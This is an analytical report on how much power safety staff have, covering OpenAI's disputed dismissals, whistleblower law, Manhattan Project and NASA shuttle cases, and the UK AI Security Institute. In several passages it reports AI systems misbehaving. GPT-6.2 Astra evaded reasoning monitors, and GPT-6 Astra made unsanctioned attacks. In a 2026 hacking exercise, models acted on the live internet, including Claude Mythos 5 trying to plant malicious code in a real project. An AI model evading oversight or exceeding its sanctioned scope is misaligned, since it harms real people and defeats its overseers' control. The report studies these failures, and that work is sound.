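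OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 and paused training before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have prompted either decision, though managers may have heard the same complaints from Robinson while he worked there. The essay is more useful as evidence of conditions inside the company. According to Huxiu, Robinson complained that he and his colleagues went from one launch to the next with hardly any time to consider fundamental changes. This fits the nine days that staff reportedly had to test GPT-4o, and a New York Times report, cited by Lau and colleagues, that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

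### Two disputed sets of dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that after a security incident he had sent some board members a memo arguing that the company was badly protected against theft by foreign governments. He said OpenAI then gave him a formal warning and later dismissed him for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers. According to him, he had removed the sensitive parts first, and colleagues often asked outsiders for comments in this way. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of warning him again.

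OpenAI denied that his security concerns, including those he took to the board, led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because they have not seen the memo or the company's findings. He has continued to influence the debate from outside the company. *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts a government AGI project, came out two months after his dismissal.

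In the second case, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct by them but did not say what the specific violations were.

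Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak and his colleagues add in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it.

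Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, so that people could still detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI supported this work, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

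The three also deny leaking to The Information for an article about a possibly less monitorable design for Astra. They say the article damaged their efforts to limit such designs. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejects this. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's statement that an internal investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns, and praised the researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust".

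The researchers' account is much more detailed than OpenAI's, which counts somewhat in their favour. But employers often have legal reasons not to publish findings about individuals, and the three researchers could only answer accusations they had heard. For instance, they mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say the company never raised it with them. Both sides could be largely right. The researchers may have broken written rules that OpenAI had been willing to ignore while it needed METR's help.

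Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni got into trouble over what they told outsiders. Safety researchers often need outside experts to check their work, but a company that fears theft has good reason to restrict what staff disclose. If the rules are vague, managers can tolerate a conversation one month and punish it the next. Even a justified dismissal can then discourage other staff from consulting outsiders, because they do not know which conversation was the offence. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

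The people who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, and in November named it among its first on-site assessors, along with Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start. Their request that OpenAI keep its models monitorable has been less successful, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

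Sayidali and colleagues describe another dispute, from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. An employer can usually find another reason for a dismissal, and sometimes that reason is true.

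### Bengio's appeal to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He does not expect adequate regulation in time. He also distrusts researchers' reasons for staying, because he once played down the dangers himself so he could keep doing work he loved.

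Bengio is recruiting them as well as advising them to leave. They could go to LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, which is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is asking people to leave for good, whatever their employers do, so the companies could not keep them by making concessions, and any effect on the companies would come from losing their labour.

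One reply is that insiders know more, and Bengio accepts that they have far more information and resources than the public. METR's investigation depended on someone like Korbak to explain the company's systems. But information is only useful if the person who has it can act on it or pass it on. According to Huxiu, Coxon told New York Magazine that staying at a company is partly a way to cope with feeling powerless, because people feel safer when they can watch the next model being trained.

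Another reply is that the company will replace anyone who leaves with someone who cares less. How much this matters depends on who else wants the job. If many equally worried researchers have applied, a leaver takes little away from the safety team and can do useful work elsewhere. If few have, the team suffers more, but the leaver also had more bargaining power before going. In at least one encouraging case, OpenAI replaced a departing head of safety systems with Saachi Jain, who later defended the cancellation of GPT-6.1 in public.

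The worry about replacement is weaker for a capabilities researcher. A researcher who leaves takes away skills that the company wants for its next model, and a less cautious successor would probably train much the same model. Bengio's advice is therefore most persuasive for people like Coxon and for safety researchers whose managers ignore their findings. It is least persuasive for someone in Korbak's position, through whom outsiders were learning what had gone wrong.

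Leaving one company for another has not always satisfied people. Jeff Wu worked on Superalignment at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He told New York Magazine that OpenAI tended to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic justified racing by describing its competitors as irresponsible. People who leave the companies altogether can still influence them. Brundage later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies. Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee in 2026, five years after he left the company, but a delay that long may be too long if Coxon's fears about the next models are right.

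### Legal protection for company staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier companies who report dangers. Developers may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting system and give anyone who files a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. This partly meets the second request in the "right to warn" letter.

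The protection applies to safety warnings only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of people it covers. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so Coxon, who trained models, would probably not have qualified.

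The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that followed the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who lost a job for making a protected report could get it back, with twice the lost pay plus interest, and could take the case to a jury if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights.

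The bill also protects reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board would probably have qualified, although he would still have had to show that he was dismissed because of it. Korbak's conversations with METR would be harder to defend, because METR is a private organisation and the bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company. It does not protect social media posts or newspaper interviews, so a company could still ask leavers not to criticise it in public, as long as it left them free to talk to officials.

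Congress has been slow to act on it. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The full Senate still had to vote.

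Other federal proposals could reduce the protection that staff already have in California. The draft Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections but would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call (2026) reports that the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

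### Secrecy law and people with security clearances

Researchers in a classified state project would sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement before seeing any secrets. Many would have to submit later books and articles to the government for review. Disclosing classified information to a journalist can be a crime, even if the information shows that a model is dangerous.

The table compares their position with that of company staff, taking the rules for intelligence agencies as the example.

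| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Intelligence staff with clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses | An "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or breach of law |
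| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers who can act | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees in Congress |
| Going to the press | Not protected | Not protected | A possible crime if the information is classified |

An agency's inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing within the agency, has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. Employees who want to approach the intelligence committees themselves must first notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

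The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy, which could be a serious obstacle for AI safety staff. If a researcher thinks a model is too dangerous to train further and the project's director disagrees, the director could call their dispute a policy disagreement. A falsified test report would fit the definition much more easily.

These channels do have an advantage over those at a company. A researcher could lawfully give the full technical details to members of Congress who control the project's budget, whereas Coxon had to persuade the public without revealing Anthropic's secrets. How well this works depends on the independence of the people who receive the complaint, and Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

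It is illegal to retaliate against people who use the proper channels, including through their clearances. But since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, judges have been very reluctant to review whether an agency was right to revoke a clearance. Korbak could look for work at another company after losing his badge, but someone who loses a clearance cannot do classified work for any employer.

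If the Energy Department or the Pentagon ran the project, the ordinary federal whistleblower law would cover most of its civilian employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that this law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", even if the danger doesn't involve 50 deaths or a breach of the law. On paper, these employees would have broader protection than a company's safety staff have in California, as long as they kept classified information within authorised channels.

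Safety staff hired to look for dangerous models might find that protection harder to use than an engineer who happened to notice one. According to a press release on Capitol Releases about a bill from Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden, "duty speech" whistleblowers, who report problems as part of their job, have had to meet a harder test for retaliation. Other government whistleblowers need to show only that their disclosure was a "contributing factor" in what the agency did to them. The bill, if passed, would apply that easier test to everyone.

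Kokotajlo refused to sign a secrecy agreement when he left. By then he knew what he wanted to say and roughly what he might lose. No one in a classified project could do the same, because recruits have to agree to lifelong secrecy before they learn what the project is doing.

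## Safety engineers and dissenting scientists in past government programmes

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs also worked under strict secrecy, and some of them objected to how the government planned to use their work. Engineers at NASA later objected to particular launches. Investigators and historians have published enough records to show what these people wanted, what power they had and who overruled them. Experts had the most influence when they controlled a technical standard and the least when they questioned whether the government should build or use a weapon.

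### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released would heat the air around them. If fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world.

Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, estimated that the first bomb would be neither hot enough nor powerful enough to start this. But nobody had measured how readily the nuclei react, so, according to Physics Today, the scientists could not call it impossible. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, took the danger very seriously. Compton told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of it.

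Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicists were satisfied before the first test, in July 1945, that the atmosphere would not ignite. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculations in a secret report the next year. They found that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to start the air burning, far larger than any then planned, and that even then the air would lose energy too quickly to keep burning. They still thought the lack of experimental data made further work "highly desirable", according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

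The physicists who worried about ignition had no veto, but they hardly needed one, because everyone in the project wanted to avoid burning the atmosphere and the people best able to assess the danger did the calculations themselves. Their result also let the project continue on schedule. The episode is good evidence that a secret government programme can investigate a catastrophic risk raised by its own staff. It is much weaker evidence that the programme would have stopped because of one, since nobody had to ask General Leslie Groves, who ran it, to give up the bomb over a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition.

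### Objections to using the bomb

By the spring of 1945 Germany was defeated, and scientists in Chicago were asking what the bomb was now for. On 2 June, Compton briefed them on the government's discussions. Nine days later, in *The Franck Report*, a committee of seven (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) appealed to the secretary of war for a demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited place before the United States used it on a city. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, their main concern was an arms race, which they thought only international control of atomic power could prevent.

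The committee had no formal power over the decision, and its members wrote in the Franck Report's preamble that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. The scientists' official channel to the government was a panel that included Compton and Oppenheimer, both of whom advised immediate military use, contrary to the Franck Report, according to the CERN Courier. Officials could therefore choose the scientific opinion that agreed with their plans, and that opinion came from the more senior people.

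The Chicago laboratory had also become less important to the project. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) explains that once the laboratory had shown that a chain reaction and plutonium production were possible, most of the work moved elsewhere. Its scientists had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, but the government no longer needed them to finish the bomb.

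Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried to reach President Truman directly. In July he and about 70 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms and had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves meanwhile looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law. The petitioners' colleagues were also divided. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, the most popular option was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and only 2 per cent wanted to keep the bomb out of combat altogether.

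Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building one. He agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason, so his departure could not encourage anyone to follow him, and the project continued without him. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

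None of this changed how the government used the bomb. The scientists who worried about ignition had asked a technical question, whether the bomb would do something nobody wanted, while Franck, Szilard and Rotblat were asking about its purpose. Physicists could not settle the question of purpose by calculation, and the officials who could settle it had no reason to think physicists were better judges of it than themselves.

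### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

Scientists had a much stronger formal position four years later. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The president appointed the committee's members, and Oppenheimer chaired it.

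The design used an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, with no upper limit. The General Advisory Committee (1949) rejected the weapon even though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. In the same report, it recommended more work on battlefield atomic bombs and studies of how to produce more material for them, so its members weren't opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

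None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. The Atomic Energy Commission then sent Truman its own divided views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949).

| Group | Members | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Committee majority | Oppenheimer and five others | Never build it |
| Committee minority | Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi | Give it up if the Soviet Union will too |
| Commission majority | David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth | Do not build it at this time |
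| Commission minority | Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss | Approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control, and build it if that fails and the military agrees |

The committee's majority argued that the Super's danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage. They also argued that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi thought that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test, so a joint promise not to develop the weapon would be worth having even without inspections. Dean replied that renouncing the Super would risk giving the Soviet Union a monopoly.

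The commission usually decided which new weapons to develop after consulting the Defense Department, but it referred this decision to Truman because the consequences were so large. Three of the five commissioners opposed the weapon and could have rejected it themselves, but they probably could not have kept control of the decision for long. A congressional committee was preparing to push for the bomb, and some scientists had, in the commission's words, "become missionaries for the project".

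The commissioners also warned Truman that an all-out programme would need scientists, who might not support it unless their leaders agreed with the policy. Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950, and no general boycott followed. Fermi, who had called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", helped with calculations at Los Alamos that summer. Bethe was reluctant at first but later joined too. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952.

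Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the country's two nuclear weapons laboratories, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. If he was right, the committee gave good advice on a subject it understood, through an official channel and before the decision, and Truman still rejected it. Its members could tell him what the weapon would do, but they couldn't make him accept their view of how the Soviet Union would behave.

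Oppenheimer had to defend the advice in 1954, at the commission's hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. He testified that the committee had not meant to oppose the bomb permanently. The government's lawyer then read out the majority's statement that the bomb "should never be produced". According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the statement had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The hearing board ruled against him two to one, and the commission then did so four to one.

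Strauss, who had been in the minority in 1949, now chaired the commission. Smyth, who had voted against the hydrogen bomb, cast the only vote for Oppenheimer. The commission's majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and his past associations with Communists, and said that his opinions on the hydrogen bomb were not a reason. It is hard to know how much those opinions mattered in private. But other government scientists could see that a lawyer might one day question them under oath about advice they had given in confidence. The Energy Department cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

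### The night before the Challenger launch

The engineers who objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 wanted to wait for warmer weather; they did not object to the programme itself. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and cold made the rings stiffer and slower to close a gap. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the rings sealed too slowly, hot gas could escape and destroy the shuttle.

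The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), and gas had leaked past some of them. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees (−3 Celsius). On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by telephone that the company advised against launching below 53 degrees.

Thiokol seemed to have a veto, because George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, though he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay, using sketches and photographs of the soot from earlier flights. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on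 his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company told NASA that it supported the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the burden of proof had changed during the call. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening its engineers were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not, because earlier flights had survived damaged O-rings. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he lacked the data to do so, though he had been trying to get it since October.

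Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch, but their company's customer wanted to go ahead. The engineers had the evidence but could only advise. Boisjoly accepted this arrangement even afterwards, testifying that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. NASA's top launch officials never heard about the objection because a manager at Marshall chose not to pass it on. The commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

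In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's safety staff took no part in the argument because nobody thought to invite them to the call. The chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of 20 to cover safety and reliability. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

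At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. The reliability staff had data showing O-ring damage in the shuttle's main booster joints on one of the first nine flights and more than half of the next sixteen. The head of reliability said the pattern "just jumps off the page at you" once the figures are put together, but nobody had done that.

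### Columbia and independent technical authority

After the accident, the commission told NASA to create a safety office independent of the shuttle programme. NASA set one up at headquarters within months, but the programmes being checked still funded most of the safety staff at its field centres. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, but NASA did not change it. In 2002 an outside task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for every launch, so that it could stop any launch.

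Columbia launched in January 2003 without such a check. Foam from its fuel tank struck the wing during the ascent. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures they needed. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had again reversed the burden of proof and that its safety staff had been "largely silent" throughout.

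The board traced this silence partly to funding. Each programme decided how much safety work to buy from a centre's safety office, so the experts' jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to criticise. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The programme could also waive its own rules. Of the 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, about three-quarters were flying under waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

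The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set technical standards and alone could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

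The board's plan would let engineers block a launch, not just argue against it. Suppose a standard forbids foam from coming off near the wing, and some comes off on one flight without doing serious damage. Under the old system, the programme could accept the risk and fly again unless somebody persuaded it not to. Under the board's plan, it would need a waiver from an engineer whose salary it does not pay and who loses nothing if the launch is delayed, and the shuttle would stay on the ground if that engineer was unsure.

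In another chapter of its report, the board warned that its changes would be "difficult to accomplish" and "internally resisted". NASA acted on the recommendation. It gave named experts formal authority over particular systems, paid them from a central pool and made them equal to programme managers on human safety. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that even the least influential employee could now reach the chief engineer, Rex Geveden, with at most two complaints. But Geveden's biggest challenge was putting the system fully into effect.

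About a year after this network began, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced it with a system based in NASA's existing engineering departments. The engineers still reported outside the programmes, but some would now judge work their own departments had done. The later arrangement had separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*.

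The shuttle flew 22 more times, until 2011, without losing a crew. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more flights safely without any reforms.

### Rickover and Naval Reactors

The board's main model was Naval Reactors, the office that develops and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than thirty years, until 1982. The office belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, whose *Powering the Navy* describes its responsibility for nuclear propulsion as "cradle-to-grave". It designs a reactor, sets the rules for operating it, trains the crew and disposes of the waste, so it cannot blame another department when something goes wrong.

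Rickover's successors have unusual protection. Under an executive order published by the Reagan Library (1982), the director serves for eight years, and the secretaries of the Navy and of energy must both agree to end the term early. The same person must head the office in both departments, and the U.S. Code (2023) requires that person to have technical experience with naval reactors. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* also gives the director direct access to the energy secretary. Congress renewed the legal basis for the order in December 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

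A director who serves for eight years can refuse a shortcut and still be in charge after the people who wanted it have left. The office also records the reason for every technical requirement, so a later manager who wants to drop one can see what it was for. Its leaders ask for minority opinions and examine a decision more closely when there are none. By 2003 the office had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable training based on its own disasters.

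The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that by 2003 the nuclear Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That is a very good record, but it can't show that accidents are almost impossible. If they happened at random, on average once every 1,800 reactor-years, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 5,500. The Navy also lost two nuclear-powered submarines in the 1960s, USS Thresher and USS Scorpion, with everyone aboard, though investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

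Rickover was in charge of building the reactors, not a safety officer who had won power over the builders. He wanted a nuclear navy, and he probably saw that one serious accident in a harbour could end it. The board noted that safety at Naval Reactors was the job of the people in charge of the technology, and not only of a separate oversight office. His career is therefore better evidence for what a careful leader can do with control of a programme than for what safety staff can do under an ordinary one. Naval Reactors has kept its record under his successors, though, so its rules and habits must deserve some of the credit.

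Two of the board's other examples are closer to what a safety team does. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre that works for the Air Force, checks each rocket from its design onwards and sends the Air Force a letter when the rocket is ready. The board credited these checks with cutting launch failures to 2.9 per cent, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the checks, since the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets. But closing even a fairly small part of that gap would be worth a lot to anyone launching an expensive satellite.

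The other example is SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding in submarines that the Navy created in 1963, two months after the loss of Thresher. The Navy restricted how deep each submarine could dive until it had completed a new certification. Managers who want to depart from a requirement need approval from the engineers who are responsible for it and from a separate group that checks compliance. Safety staff gained authority soon after an accident, as they did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The Navy has kept SUBSAFE for decades, whereas NASA began to dismantle its network of independent experts within about a year.

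### How much these cases can show

In both shuttle accidents, engineers lost the argument because they had to prove that a flight was unsafe. SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation gave engineers more influence by requiring someone to show that a vessel or rocket was safe before it went ahead. Independent funding and long tenure helped people insist on such proof, but only on technical questions. No technical authority could have resolved Franck's objection to bombing a city, because the bomb worked as its designers intended.

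These cases, however, are a poor sample because they are famous. Challenger and Columbia are well known because the engineers' concerns were justified and managers overruled or ignored them. When managers listen to engineers and nothing goes wrong, few people outside hear about it. Shortly after noon on 27 January 1986, for example, NASA called off that day's Challenger launch because of strong crosswinds, after about half an hour of discussion. Hardly anyone remembers that decision. A history of every launch that NASA postponed would make its safety rules look much stronger, though it might be less informative about what happens when the evidence is unclear.

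The cases also overlap. The two shuttle accidents happened at one agency, which had many of the same faults each time, and Oppenheimer was involved in both weapons decisions. The board chose its naval and Air Force examples because they had good records, and other programmes with similar rules may have had worse results.

Finally, engineers understood most of these hazards better than anyone understands the risks of advanced AI. Reactor designers could calculate how a core would behave, and Boisjoly could show photographs of soot from earlier flights. He still lost the argument because he could not say how likely the seal was to fail. A safety researcher who suspects that a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test would find it even harder to estimate a probability, and might have no comparable evidence to show.

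## Safety researchers in government AI bodies, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ safety researchers to test frontier models, often before release, and tell their governments what they find. Neither builds frontier models, so their researchers criticise other organisations' work, whereas safety staff in a state project would be criticising their own employer's. But these researchers still answer to politicians, and the two bodies have fared very differently since 2025.

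### The UK institute's resources and powers

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is still part of a government department. It reports that it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Companies also let it test leading models before release. Some of its senior people came from those companies, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

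In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of its existing budget. Researchers there have less reason to worry about getting enough chips in the short term than OpenAI's Superalignment team had.

The AI Security Institute can use its own computing power to study models whose weights are public. It found, for instance, that two recent Chinese models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in 2025. It depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their newest models.

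Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that an MP asked the government in July 2025 whether it planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by the existing regulators of the industries that use them. Parallel Parliament also records that a House of Lords question that October, about binding regulatory functions, got much the same answer. In August 2026, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* complained that Britain had "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models" and was still calling for compulsory testing before release.

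### The change of name in 2025

In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described this as part of a turn towards business. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

This did little to set back researchers worried about losing control of AI. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, already covered both safety and security, and in 2026 the institute was still studying alignment, the control of misaligned systems, and whether models could copy themselves or evade their supervisors. It has worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and its budget has grown.

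Its leaders have changed more often. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, gave up her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason, and she continues to advise the government part-time.

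### What the tests have changed

Government testers have had their clearest effect on companies by finding faults that the companies were glad to fix. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American testers had found ways around its models' safeguards, and that one discovery had led it to restructure those safeguards. The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Without the testers these flaws might have remained, but neither company had to give up a product or a launch date to fix them.

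The institute's results on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks were less welcome. They came out after OpenAI had launched the model, and there is no public sign that OpenAI restricted Astra because of them. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but attributed that decision to its own tests.

The institute has had more visible influence on its own government. In November 2026 its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors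 also said they were highly uncertain.

Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and asked the institute to publish the letter. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute will draft standards for the other governments to discuss.

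Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack that he thought AI had assisted had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. He may have wanted to act before the letter came and found it useful. Even so, the institute's directors got a prime minister to repeat their warning in public within days, which Superalignment's leaders never got Altman to do.

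None of this restricts any model yet. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but they can refuse.

### A safety error in the institute's own tests

In July 2026 the institute made a serious mistake of its own while running a hacking exercise. Seven models made 122 attempts in total to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of those attempts a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. One of the project's maintainers rejected the code, and the institute has found no evidence of harm.

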